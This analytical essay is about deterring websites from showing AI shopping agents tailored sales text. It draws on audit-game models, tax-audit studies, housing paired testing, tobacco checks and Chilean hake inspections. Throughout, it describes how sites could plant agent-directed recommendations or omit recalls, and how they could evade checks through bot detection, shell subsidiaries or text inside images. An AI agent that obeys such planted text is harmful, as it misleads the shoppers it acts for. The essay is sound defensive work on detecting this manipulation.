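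When Chen and colleagues fetched their flagged pages again four to five days later, 90% of the alterations aimed at AI agents were still there. This figure is useful mainly as a baseline for how steady such alterations are at present. It is weaker evidence of how steady they would be under spot checks, because most were harmless differences in how the page was built, and no spot checks were giving the sites a reason to vary them.

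All of this assumes that the site chooses at random which visits get tailored pages. If a retailer tailored pages only for agents that already had something in the basket, a check that loads a single page would never detect it.

### Spreading a limited budget

An auditor that lacks the resources to check every site at the full rate has to decide which sites to check. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) study this choice using the example of a hospital whose employees might open patients' records without a proper reason. The hospital can audit only one of many record accesses. It announces a probability of auditing each one and a level of punishment, and an employee then commits whichever violation benefits them most. Punishment also hurts the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

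In the best solution, each record gets either no audits or just enough to make violating it no more rewarding than the violation the employee would otherwise choose. With fewer audits, the employee would violate that record instead, and any extra audits would be wasted.

An advertising agency might have one piece of sales text to show AI agents. It can place the text on a large retailer's site, a publisher's site, or a throwaway domain of its own. In every case, the agency receives the gain and bears the penalty, and the chance of exposure is 0.5.

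| | Gain per day | Penalty | Rate at which tailoring stops paying | Rate that leaves the agency 200 dollars a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2% | 1.6% |
| Publisher | 300 | 20,000 | 3% | 1% |
| Throwaway domain | 200 | 50 | None | 0% |

To make the text unprofitable on both established sites, the auditor must check them at a combined rate of 5%, or once every 20 days between them. A lower rate is enough to make the agency leave, because it can always earn 200 dollars a day on its throwaway domain. It will leave the retailer and the publisher once each is worth less than that, which takes slightly more than 1.6% for the retailer and 1% for the publisher, or about 2.6% in total. The auditor doesn't check the throwaway domain, because checks there achieve nothing. If the auditor had divided the same 2.6% equally among the three sites, the retailer would still have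 been worth 567 dollars a day to the agency, and the text would have stayed there.

The text has then moved to a domain with no reputation. That is an improvement if agents rely less on unknown domains than on large retailers, and a vendor can make sure they do.

The calculation changes if the retailer and the publisher write their own sales text, because neither can swap its own site for another. Each then chooses between tailoring and honesty, so deterrence requires the full rate of 2% for the retailer and 3% for the publisher. A lower rate may deter no one. If the auditor can check 300 such publishers at an average rate of 1%, spreading the checks evenly deters none of them. If it instead announces a 3% rate for 100 named publishers, it deters those 100, and it can draw a new group each year.

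The follow-up paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), allows many audits at once and lets each inspector cover only certain targets. Spot checks have the same restriction because only Anthropic can send a genuine request as Claude. If a publisher tailors its pages for Claude alone, OpenAI's checks will never expose it. A programme run by one vendor therefore protects that vendor's users, but it protects other people only if sites treat all agents alike.

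Blocki and colleagues also suggest grouping similar targets into types. A hospital, for example, might have one policy for celebrities' records and another for everyone else's. An auditor of websites would have little choice but to do the same. The researchers' program took 81 minutes on a desktop computer to find a solution for 200 targets and 100 inspectors, so it could not feasibly have worked out a separate rate for each of a million sites. A few dozen types, based on trade and number of agent visits, would be manageable.

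The hospital model assumes that if an audit misses a violation, someone else, such as a journalist or a government agency, will discover it later. Outsiders may never discover tailored pages, so the auditor can't use past scandals to work out which sites gain most, and has to estimate g from agent traffic and the prices of the goods on sale.

### What the programme would cost

Checking a million sites on 2% of days takes 20,000 checks a day. Chen and colleagues made 18 requests per check, fetching each page under 15 different names and three times as an ordinary browser. At that rate, a vendor would send 360,000 requests a day, about as many as the researchers sent in their two-hour sweep. A vendor interested only in its own agent needs four requests per check, one under the agent's declared name and three as an ordinary browser, which comes to 80,000 a day.

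Computing is therefore a minor cost. But the published sweep was a measurement and did little to disguise its requests. A server set up to detect checks would easily spot 18 requests sent in about a minute from one campus address under 16 names. A covert programme has to pay for ordinary home connections and full browsers, and space out its visits while keeping the two requests in each comparison close together in time.

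Reviewers are likely to cost more. When Chen and colleagues posed as AI agents, they found altered content on 3.2% to 4.6% of sites, depending on the name they used. If 4% of the daily checks produce a difference that somebody has to look at, that is 800 pairs a day. At ten minutes each, they would occupy about 17 people. The number should fall as reviewers learn which harmless differences recur, but it will rise again whenever a popular web-publishing tool changes how it serves agents.

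If each check costs a dollar in total, the programme's 20,000 checks a day cost 7.3 million dollars a year. If a check has a 0.05 chance of exposing a tailored page instead of 0.5, the same deterrence takes 200,000 checks a day and costs 73 million dollars a year. An auditor with such a low chance of exposing tailored pages should spend heavily on better disguises before paying for more checks.

Checking every site at the same rate is also wasteful. Most of the million sites probably see few agents and have little to gain from tailoring. A small shop that could make $10 a day from it, and would lose $10,000 if exposed, needs checking on only 0.2% of days.

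### Rare checks and huge penalties

Raising the penalty seems much cheaper. If it were 10 million dollars instead of 100,000, checking the retailer on only 0.02% of days, or about once every 14 years, would be enough to deter it. A million sites would then need 200 checks a day, and one person could probably review the results.

The most basic problem with large penalties is that a site can't lose more than it has. If the retailer is worth 300,000 dollars, that is the most a 10 million dollar penalty can cost it. At a checking rate of 0.02%, its expected loss is 30 dollars a day against a gain of 1,000. A throwaway domain is the extreme case, but larger companies can also limit their losses by running the tailored pages through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

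Wrongful penalties also become harder to bear when checks are rarer and penalties larger. Suppose one check in 1,000 on an honest site ends in a wrongful penalty. With 20,000 checks a day and a penalty of 100,000 dollars, 20 honest sites a day would each lose 100,000 dollars. With 200 checks a day and a penalty of 10 million dollars, one honest site would lose 10 million dollars every five days. Both average 2 million dollars a day in total, or 2 dollars for each site in the programme. An honest retailer could treat a loss of 2 dollars a day as a cost of doing business, but not a small chance of ruin. It might well block agents altogether, or drop the harmless bare-text version of its pages that could set off a false alarm.

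Neither version of the programme could work with that error rate. At 20,000 checks a day, keeping wrongful penalties below ten a year would require fewer than 1.4 errors per million checks, which no single comparison is likely to achieve. The auditor would need to detect tailoring repeatedly before accusing anyone, and people would reasonably demand more proof for larger penalties. Requiring more proof lowers q, so the auditor has to check more often and loses part of the saving.

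Very large penalties for every offence also remove what economists call marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a small offence over a serious one. For example, a retailer in the weeks before Christmas might gain 1,500 dollars a day by showing agents flattering descriptions of a product, and 4,000 by hiding a safety recall from them. Spot checks have a 1% chance of exposing either offence each day. If both carry a penalty of 100,000 dollars, the expected penalty is 1,000 a day, so the retailer nets 3,000 by hiding the recall and only 500 by flattery. If hiding the recall carries a penalty of 500,000, its expected penalty rises to 5,000 a day, and the retailer does better with flattery. An auditor cannot set a higher penalty for hiding the recall if its penalty for flattery is already the most the retailer can pay.

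Blocki and colleagues' 2014 model contains an extreme version of this idea. When the auditor can set a separate punishment for each target, the best plan assigns no punishment to the violation the adversary ends up choosing and uses punishments for the other violations to steer the adversary towards it. A real programme is unlikely to announce that some tailoring will go unpunished, but it could reasonably penalise the mild kinds much less.

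Penalties also have to be larger for offences that are harder to detect. The legal scholar Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers choose the forms of evasion the government has most trouble detecting, because the chance of detection varies widely between items on a tax return while the penalties stay the same. He proposes a self-adjusting penalty. A retailer facing a flat penalty has a similar choice. If the chance of exposure is 0.5 for altered text and 0.05 for an altered price inside a picture, the retailer will alter the picture. The penalty for altering the picture would have to be ten times as large to make both options equally unattractive.

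A penalty well below what a site can pay requires more checks for the same deterrence. But raising the penalty stops reducing the number of checks needed once the site can't pay more or the auditor can't be sure enough to impose it. For many sites, that limit will come long before one check in 14 years is enough.

### When sites pay to hide

So far q has depended only on the auditor's skill, but a site can also lower it by spending money to recognise undeclared visitors. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

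At an announced checking rate of 2.1%, tailoring loses the retailer an average of 50 dollars a day. If a bot-detection company then offers a service for 200 dollars a day that cuts the exposure chance from 0.5 to 0.05, the retailer's expected penalties with the service fall to 105 dollars a day, and tailoring earns it 695 dollars a day after all costs. Restoring deterrence through the penalty alone would mean raising it from 100,000 dollars to about 762,000. At that level, a second service that halved the exposure chance again would be worth 400 dollars a day to the retailer, which would create a market for better hiding.

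The legal scholar Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that, as a general principle, a higher penalty discourages some people from breaking a rule but encourages those who still break it to spend more on concealment. That spending is a pure waste for society, and theories of law enforcement mostly leave it out, even though they count what the authorities spend on detection.

Sanchirico thinks that penalising the hiding as well works poorly, because a penalty for covering up gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up. Companies that shred documents on a regular schedule, for instance, usually escape punishment, since saving storage space is a believable motive. Websites have an even better excuse, because they buy bot detection to stop scrapers and ticket touts. An auditor would struggle to prove that a retailer also bought it to detect spot checks.

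Sanchirico prefers to arrange investigations so that effort spent on hiding achieves less. Making concealment harder isn't enough, because violators may respond by trying harder. For spot checks, the best candidate is the volunteer's browser, where even an expensive detector would find nothing. The retailer could respond by treating every visitor it is unsure about as an agent, but then some real customers would see the sales text meant for machines, and one of them might post a screenshot.

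It is less clear whether the auditor should rely on frequent checks or on large penalties when sites can hide. The economist Langlais extends Malik's model and finds that the maximum fine is the best choice after all if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the frequency of sanctions than to their size. Spot checks may meet that condition, because every undeclared fetch gives a site's bot detection another example to learn from. This is a reason to make fewer, better checks, as far as the limits on penalties allow.

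In the same model, tougher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests but more crimes, because offenders hide better. A fall in exposures could therefore mean either that sites have stopped tailoring pages or that they have bought better software for detecting the checks. Hidden test sites can help distinguish these cases, but only if they run the same commercial bot detection as the retailers. A test site without it would still show a high chance of exposure long after real sites had learned to recognise the checks.

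Sanchirico also recommends exploiting the trust that concealment usually requires among several people. An employee told to destroy documents may secretly keep a set to trade for leniency if prosecutors arrive. Tailoring also involves several people, including the developer who writes the code, the marketing staff who write the text and perhaps an outside agency that sells the space. An auditor could offer a reward, or a reduced penalty, to whichever of them comes forward first. A saved copy of the code would expose the retailer even if its server had recognised every undeclared fetch.

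## What tax audits show about random checks

The calculations so far assume that a site weighs what it gains by tailoring against what it expects to lose. Tax authorities can test whether people weigh gains and losses this way. Several of them audit a random sample of taxpayers and record what everyone pays afterwards, so researchers can compare audited taxpayers with similar ones who were not selected.

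### Why so many people pay

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. A taxpayer decides how much income to hide, knowing the chance p of an audit. In the simplest version an audit always finds the hidden income, and the taxpayer then owes the evaded tax plus a penalty of λ times that tax. Evading one dollar saves a dollar now and costs 1 + λ dollars with chance p, so the average gain is

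1 − p(1 + λ)

With a 1% chance of an audit and a penalty of 75% of the evaded tax, a taxpayer gains about $0.98 on average for every dollar of tax evaded. *Why do people pay taxes?* (2007) gives realistic ranges of 1% to 3% for the chance of an audit and 0.5 to 2 times the evaded tax for the penalty. Even at the top of both ranges, the average gain is $0.91 per dollar evaded.

Evasion is profitable until the audit probability p reaches 1/(1 + λ), which is 57% in the first example. This is the checking-rate formula, a = g/(qF), with a gain g of 1, certain exposure (q = 1) and a penalty F of 1.75. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites an official estimate that Americans underreported only 16.7% of the individual income tax they owed between 2014 and 2016. The formula would predict that nearly everybody cheats, because tax authorities audit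 far fewer than 57% of taxpayers.

Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, fitted the model to small firms in Uruguay and found that it still predicts total evasion at any reasonable level of risk aversion, whereas the actual evasion rate for value added tax (VAT) there is about 26%. One way to match that figure was to add a 57.5% chance that something other than an audit would catch the firm.

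### Income that someone else reports

Many taxpayers who cheat can be caught without a random audit. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of over 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

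The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the authority. Evasion was common on income that only the taxpayer reported. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports that Danes hid 14.9% of their self-employment income but only 1.1% of their wages, compared with 26.1% and 3.5% in Britain. Both the audits and the letters led Danes to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on the income that third parties reported for them.

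Automatic matching explains much of why employees report their wages even though only 1% of returns are audited. An employee who hides wages is almost certain to be caught, because a computer compares the tax return with the employer's report. The audit rate therefore greatly understates that employee's chance of being caught.

The agent's vendor is in a similar position to the tax authority. It already has the copy its agent received, and anyone who independently records the page shown to humans can supply the copy to compare it with. Many retailers send their prices to comparison services, so the vendor could detect a false price shown to agents for the vacuum cleaner without fetching anything. But nobody routinely reports the wording of product descriptions. If retailers behave like the Danish taxpayers, they will leave prices alone and tailor the descriptions, so spot checks should concentrate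 on descriptions. Volunteers could extend third-party reporting to the descriptions by submitting copies from their own browsers.

### Whether people respond to the odds

Bergolo's team tested the model's central claim. Uruguay's tax authority sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters contained only general information. Others also gave the probability of an audit within three years and the average penalty. The researchers calculated each pair of figures from a random sample of fifty similar firms, so the figures reflected real data but varied randomly from letter to letter. The audit probability ranged from 2% to 25%, and the penalty from 15% to 68%.

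Firms that received the figures paid 7.0% more VAT over the next year than firms that received the plain letter. In the second year the effect was half as large and could have been due to chance. But which figures a firm received made no detectable difference. In the researchers' preferred version of the model, each extra percentage point of audit risk should have raised payments by about 4.5%. The estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the data ruled out anything above 0.41%.

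In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no figures put their chance of an audit at 40.7% on average, when it was really 11.7%. Firms that had received them put it at 35.2%. The letter had apparently made audits seem less likely, yet it had increased payments. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that any mention of audits frightens owners, whatever the odds.

People probably do respond to the odds of an audit, but much less than the taxpayer in Allingham and Sandmo's model would. In a separate trial, the authority told 4,048 high-risk firms that they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of being audited. Those told 50% paid about 5% more. The difference could be due to chance, but it isn't small compared with the 7% effect of the main letter. In Denmark, the threat of a certain audit also had a stronger effect than the threat of a 50% chance.

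Announcing spot checks is therefore valuable in itself, particularly with small shops and publishers. The auditor should repeat the announcement every year, since the effect of a single letter fades. The Uruguayan firms paid more tax even as their fear of audits shrank, so publishing the true rate of checks may also do less harm than one would expect from theories in which an authority benefits from exaggerated fears.

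The result may not carry over to a large retailer, because the experiment excluded large firms and the researchers tried to reach owners personally. The auditor should still check large sites at the calculated rate.

### What an audit does to the person audited

Most research on random audits examines how taxpayers behave after being audited. In laboratory experiments, people often cheat more right after an audit. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in craters because they believed no second shell would land in the same place.

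Taxpayers tend to pay more tax after a random audit. Advani and colleagues studied more than 53,000 British tax returns that the tax authority had selected at random between 1999 and 2009. About a third of the completed audits found unpaid tax, and the average audit brought in £826. Over the next five years, audited taxpayers also paid on average about £1,230 more than comparable taxpayers who had not been selected.

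*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in the United States. The increase in payments after random in-person audits was worth 3.2 times the initial revenue and lasted through all 14 years of data. *Do Tax Audits Have a Dynamic Impact?* (Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues, 2024) found that audited businesses in Rwanda reported more for three years, and that comprehensive audits worked better than narrow ones.

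Advani and colleagues infer that the British audits raised reported income by giving the tax authority information. A pension barely changes from year to year, so once the authority knows its size, a lower figure stands out, whereas a drop in a self-employed plumber's earnings might be real. The increase in reported pension income was still about 80% of its peak six years later, while the increases in self-employment income and dividends had nearly vanished after three. Fear does not seem to explain the result, because the audits changed later reporting only among taxpayers whose returns had contained errors.

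Exposing a website gives the auditor a similar record. If the retailer removes its sales text, the auditor can save the corrected product description and compare it with what agents receive later. This works well for a vacuum cleaner that stays on sale for three years, but badly for a news site's front page, because the content there changes all the time. The auditor should also check again often, because a retailer can restore its sales text overnight, whereas a taxpayer files once a year.

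Not every audit improves behaviour. Beer and colleagues compared about 17,000 audited self-employed Americans with similar unaudited people. These audits were not random, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. Face-to-face audits raised reported tax by 21% to 42%. Audits by post raised it by 26% in the first year if they began after the taxpayer had filed the next return. If they began earlier, reported tax fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. The researchers could not explain the difference.

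Earlier research has found that an audit can encourage evasion when it misses what the taxpayer has hidden. This is a reason not to send websites individual notices of a clean result. A retailer that was tailoring its pages at the time would learn from such a notice that the auditor's disguise had failed, or that the auditor's comparison had missed the tailored text. A general announcement would not reveal this.

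Notices are more useful when the error is innocent. *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions* (Christiansen, 2024) used auditors' impressions of whether self-employed people meant to comply. After random audits, those who had erred inadvertently complied better, but the kind of taxpayer the authority normally singles out for audit did not. A retailer that forgot to update the price on its bare-text page will probably fix it when told, but one that deliberately put sales text there needs a penalty.

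### Random checks and checks on suspicion

Tax authorities choose most audits based on suspicion. In the British data, the yearly chance of an audit was 2.8% for targeted audits and 0.04% for random ones, a ratio of 70 to 1.

The economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde made a theoretical case for targeting in 1985. If a tax authority announces that it will audit everyone who reports an income below $60,000 and nobody else, someone who earns $50,000 has no reason to report less, because an audit is certain. Someone who earns $100,000 can safely report $60,000. In their model, such a cutoff does at least as well as random audits in which everyone has the same chance of being audited, because the authority spends nothing on auditing people who report high incomes.

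The audits then find only honest people, while the cheats report just above the cutoff. It would therefore be a mistake to judge the policy by the money its audits recover. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) makes this point about firms. Raising the cutoff brings a few more firms within reach of an audit, but it also raises the profits reported by every firm above it, including firms that no auditor will visit. The money recovered from one more audit does not include that rise in reported profits.

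A vendor could use a cutoff too, because it can read the copy its agent received before deciding whether to check. For example, it might check every page that tells agents which product to recommend. Retailers would soon learn to use milder text, such as calling the more expensive vacuum cleaner "popular with families" instead of telling agents to recommend it. This would still be an improvement if milder text misleads fewer shoppers. But the rule works only if the vendor knows what suspicious text looks like, and the vendor can't detect an omission, such as a missing safety recall, from the agent's copy alone.

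Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 why an authority should often choose at random even among suspicious reports. If penalties are heavy enough, the chance of an audit deters a cautious taxpayer, so auditing every suspicious report wastes money. They also found that the authority should reward people whose audited reports turn out to be truthful.

The reward has a simple effect on the formula for spot checks. Let R be the value to a site of passing a check, perhaps through a public badge. An honest site earns aR a day on average. A tailoring site earns g − aqF + a(1 − q)R, because it also collects the reward when a check misses the tailoring. The two are equal when

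a = g/(q(F + R))

A dollar of reward therefore deters as much as a dollar of penalty. For the small shop that gains 10 dollars a day and would lose 10,000 if exposed, a badge worth 2,500 dollars would cut the necessary rate of checks from 0.2% of days to 0.16%. However, a tailoring site that receives the badge learns that its tailoring went undetected.

Checking all sites at the same random rate still deters some more than others. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies a firm that randomly audits people who game its automated decisions. Those with the most to lose stop gaming the decisions first. Deterring everyone is worthwhile only as the cost of an audit approaches zero, because the last few, like the owners of throwaway domains, have very little to lose.

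### Why authorities keep a random sample

Advani and colleagues explain that the British tax authority audits some people at random for two reasons. It means that any taxpayer could be audited, including those who know how to avoid looking suspicious. The authority also learns how much evasion there is and what predicts it, which improves its targeted audits.

Targeted audits can't show how common cheating is overall, because they reveal little about people nobody suspected. If an auditor checks only sites with strange text and finds that 10% of them tailor pages to AI agents, the share of all sites that do so could be almost anything. The auditor also can't discover new kinds of tailoring that the rules for choosing suspicious sites don't cover.

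A random sample of websites could be small. Suppose an auditor with 20,000 checks a day copies the British ratio and spends about 280 of them on randomly chosen sites. It would make 8,400 random checks in 30 days. If 1% of sites tailor pages for AI agents and each check of such a site has a 50% chance of exposing it, the auditor would find about 42 cases and could estimate the true share at roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

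The reliability of that estimate depends on how likely an audit is to expose evasion. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that random audits in the United States from 2006 to 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion that ran through offshore intermediaries and certain private businesses. Random selection ensured that rich taxpayers were in the sample, but auditors still couldn't see what those taxpayers had hidden. An outside auditor's estimate would likewise miss sites that show their sales text only to verified fetchers.

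### Where websites differ from taxpayers

Spot checks cost far less than tax audits, so an auditor of websites can afford to check at a much higher rate than a tax authority could. Beer and colleagues put the average cost of an American audit at $6,418 in person and $564 by post. If a spot check costs a dollar, one in-person audit would pay for a year of checks on nearly 900 sites, with each site checked on 2% of days.

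Penalties on the scale used for taxes would be far too small to deter tailoring. Tax penalties are usually a multiple of the tax evaded. If a retailer had to pay 1.75 times one day's gain, it would keep tailoring even if the auditor checked it every day. With an exposure chance of 0.5, it would gain 1,000 dollars a day and lose 875 on average. The 2% rate is enough only because the assumed penalty is a hundred times the daily gain. Tax audits partly solve this problem by covering several years of returns at once. A vendor could similarly check the copies its agents received in the past, if somebody had also kept the pages shown to humans on those days.

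Tax audits also differ in timing, because a taxpayer files a return before knowing whether an audit will follow and can't rewrite it when the auditor arrives. A web server can still change the page it serves if it recognises the auditor. Tax studies therefore offer good evidence on how people react to the threat of a check, but almost none on how to keep a check from being recognised.

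## What mystery shopping shows about covert checks

Letting agents and shopkeepers, like web servers, can behave better when they recognise an inspector. Regulators and researchers get round this by mystery shopping, in which the inspector poses as an ordinary customer. Their experience shows what makes a covert check work and how the people being inspected respond.

### Two customers who differ in one trait

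A single test purchase can prove that a shop broke a ban on selling cigarettes to 16-year-olds, since the sale is illegal however the shop treats other customers. Discrimination is harder to prove, because a landlord may have an honest reason to turn away any one person. Researchers therefore send a matched pair of people who differ in a single trait and compare how the landlord treats them. Spot checks of web pages compare two fetches for the same reason.

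The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored four national studies of this kind since 1977. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports the fourth, which included more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each test began with a randomly chosen advertisement and used two testers, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers matched the testers by sex and age, and gave both an invented income that qualified them for the home.

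According to *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015), the two testers then contact the agent separately, follow the same script, and write down what happened without speaking to each other. The order of contact was random in 2012. In 1977 the Black tester always went first to rental homes and the white tester to homes for sale, so any advantage of arriving first would have distorted the results.

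The two fetches in a spot check also have to match in everything except the declaration. If the declared request comes from Virginia and the undeclared one from a home in Ohio, a price difference may reflect only the region.

The trait being tested must also be visible to those being checked. Turner and colleagues found that testers whose ethnicity was easy to identify met more discrimination than those who could pass for white. Similarly, an outside auditor that uses an agent's name but can't pass verification will miss pages that a site tailors only for verified fetchers.

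### Why one pair proves little

If an agent shows a flat to a white tester and tells a Black tester two hours later that it has gone, somebody may have rented it in between. In the 2012 study, according to figures reproduced by the housing charity NLIHC, agents told the white renter about more homes than the Black renter in 27.5% of tests, but told the Black renter about more in 18.5%.

Researchers call the first figure the gross measure and subtract the second from it to get the net measure, which here is 9 percentage points. This removes differences that arise by chance, as long as chance favours each tester equally often. Oh and Yinger point out that it can also remove too much, because some agents deliberately favour minority customers in certain neighbourhoods.

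A three-person "sandwich test" directly measures chance differences in treatment. Ross explains in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* that two of the three testers are the same race, so race can't explain any difference in how the housing agent treats those two.

With so much chance variation, a finding needs many pairs. Let w be the share of pairs that favour the white tester, m the share that favour the minority tester, and n the number of pairs. The standard error of the net measure, which is its typical chance error, is

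√((w + m − (w − m)²)/n)

The 2000 study planned 72 rental tests in each metropolitan area. With 72 pairs and the 2012 figures, the standard error is 7.9 points, almost as large as the 9-point difference. A 9-point difference needs about 215 pairs to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size requires about 440.

Web pages probably vary less than letting agents do. Suppose that sales text appears only in the AI agent's copy of a page in 3% of comparisons and, because advertisements change between visits, only in the ordinary visitor's copy in 1%. The net measure is then 2 percentage points, and about 380 pairs are enough to establish it. An auditor that makes 20,000 checks a day would finish them in half an hour.

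That would prove that some websites tailor their pages, but not which ones. In about 11 of the 380 pairs, only the agent would see sales text, and about 4 of those would be due to chance. If the auditor accused all 11 sites, about a third of the accusations would be wrong.

Judging a single landlord takes several tests of that landlord. *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) develops methods for doing this with employers, using several fictitious applications to each job advertisement. An employer or landlord might become suspicious after a few similar approaches, but follow-up comparisons on a large website are easier to hide among its thousands of daily visits.

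### How discrimination changed between studies

The four HUD studies weren't identical, but they give a rough picture of how agents' behaviour changed. Oh and Yinger give these figures for tests with Black and white renters:

| Study | Agent offers the advertised home only to the white renter | Net measure | Agent shows the white renter more homes | Net measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 30% | 19 points | 27% | 6 points |
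| 1989 | 19% | 7 points | 34% | 19 points |
| 2000 | 12% | 4 points | 23% | 7 points |
| 2012 | 5% | 0 points | 18% | 3 points |

Outright refusals fell in every study. The gap in the number of homes shown grew before it shrank, and Turner and colleagues suggest that agents who had stopped refusing Black renters may have shown them fewer homes instead. The tests probably did little to cause the decline directly, because these studies carried no penalties and Congress strengthened the fair housing law in 1988.

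Tailoring could become subtler in the same way. A retailer that stops telling agents to recommend the expensive vacuum cleaner might instead leave out a favourable review of the cheap one. An auditor that looks only for added text would record this as an improvement.

### Tobacco checks with money at stake

Two American programmes combine covert purchases with penalties. The first, set up by the Synar Amendment of 1992, penalises states. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, the amendment required each state to ban tobacco sales to under-18s, enforce the ban, and carry out random, unannounced inspections every year. A state that failed to comply could lose up to 40% of a federal grant for treating and preventing substance abuse.

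The penalty is now milder. SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, says a state can lose at most 10% of its grant. A state can avoid that loss by submitting a plan for improvement and spending its own money on it. The target is that no more than 20% of shops break the law.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required states to inspect a probability sample of shops that reflected where young people lived and which shops they could reach. States could not preselect shops with past violations, because the inspections had to measure overall compliance as well as catch offenders.

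*Minnesota Synar Rates*, a table of the state's results, shows that 30.2% of shops broke the law in 1996. The rate was still 27.7% in 1999, then fell to 19.2% in 2000, 9.9% in 2003 and 1.0% in 2012.

The inspections may not have caused the whole drop. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also penalised shops from 1996 until 2000, when the Supreme Court ruled that it had no authority to do so. Minnesota's rate barely moved in those years and fell fastest afterwards, so the early FDA fines are a poor explanation for the drop. But the FDA gained new powers in 2009, which could help explain why the rate fell from 9.0% that year to 1.0% in 2012. Fewer teenagers were also smoking, and shops may have learned to recognise test buyers.

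States also have a conflict of interest, because they run the inspections and lose money if the results are bad. A state could lower its violation rate by sending buyers who look especially young. A vendor that measured tailoring on its advertisers' sites would have a similar conflict.

A penalty written into law can still go unenforced. SAMHSA told states that it would not penalise violation rates above 20% for fiscal years 2021 to 2023, while they adapted to a new minimum age of 21. Many states completed only some of their inspections for the 2021 report, and some completed none.

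The FDA penalises the shops themselves. It sends an underage buyer with an inspector, and neither identifies themselves to the shop, according to the FDA. The agency publishes the results in a searchable database. CSP Daily News' *A Refresher on FDA Retail Tobacco Compliance Checks* gives the penalties as they stood in 2016:

| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| First | Warning letter |
| Second within 12 months | $275 |
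| Third within 24 months | $550 |
| Fourth within 24 months | $2,200 |
| Fifth within 36 months | $5,501 |
| Sixth within 48 months | $11,002 |

The FDA can also ban a shop from selling tobacco after five repeated violations within 36 months. CSP Daily News reports that the agency makes unannounced checks during such a ban.

A warning for a first offence is fair to a shop that made an honest mistake, but the time limits make the later penalties depend on how often the FDA checks. Under these steps, a shop that failed a check every 8 months would pay $19,528 over 40 months, or about $16 a day, while one that failed every 15 months would receive only warning letters.

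The same could happen with spot checks. If an auditor checks a small shop's website on 0.2% of days and each check has a 50% chance of exposing tailoring, it catches the site about once in 1,000 days. After a first exposure, the site has a 70% chance of going a year without another, so if warnings expired after 12 months, the shop would usually start again with a clean record. Past exposures should therefore count for several years on sites that the auditor rarely checks. Owners of throwaway domains could still escape their record by buying a new name, which is easier than changing a tobacco shop's address.

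### Fish sellers who learned the schedule

The best evidence on how offenders adapt comes from Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment run with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. It covered 106 groups of vendors, each of which moved between several street markets during the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 groups to receive inspections. Inspectors confiscated any illegal hake they found and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

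The researchers also randomly varied the timing and frequency of the inspections. Some groups had a fixed schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at 9 a.m., while for others the day changed from week to week. Separately, some groups received one visit a week and others received more.

To measure the results, 29 mystery shoppers tried to buy hake. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' typical customers, and nobody told them which markets were due for inspections. They asked for hake even when none was on display.

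The inspections made vendors 17.8 percentage points less likely to sell fresh hake openly. But some vendors had moved the fish to a cooler behind the stall, and others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban, an excuse inspectors often accepted. When the researchers counted this fish too, the drop was 13.0 points and could have been due to chance.

The type of schedule mattered more than the average suggests. The rows below divide the same 83 groups in two different ways:

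| Inspections | Groups of vendors | Fall in the chance of finding any hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 39 | 6.0 points | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable schedule | 44 | 19.2 points | $4.51 |
| More than one visit a week | 34 | 7.0 points | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | 49 | 16.2 points | $4.13 |

The advantage of unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance. Vendors visited on a fixed schedule seem to have learned which markets were safe and sold their hake there, but this part of the evidence is weaker because the agency chose which markets to visit.

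The result for frequency is more surprising, but it is less certain because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that vendors learn from each inspection both that inspections are likely and how to get through one. The second lesson can outweigh the first. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were hiding or "freezing" it. Some vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres did the same, but none further away did, so the tricks had probably spread by word of mouth.

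This doesn't mean that an auditor of websites should check as rarely as possible. In the researchers' model, frequent inspections work better again once vendors have learned all they can. Chilean vendors could also see every inspector, whereas a retailer learns little from an undeclared fetch that it doesn't notice. The retailer learns most when the auditor presents evidence, so how much that evidence reveals may matter more than the number of checks.

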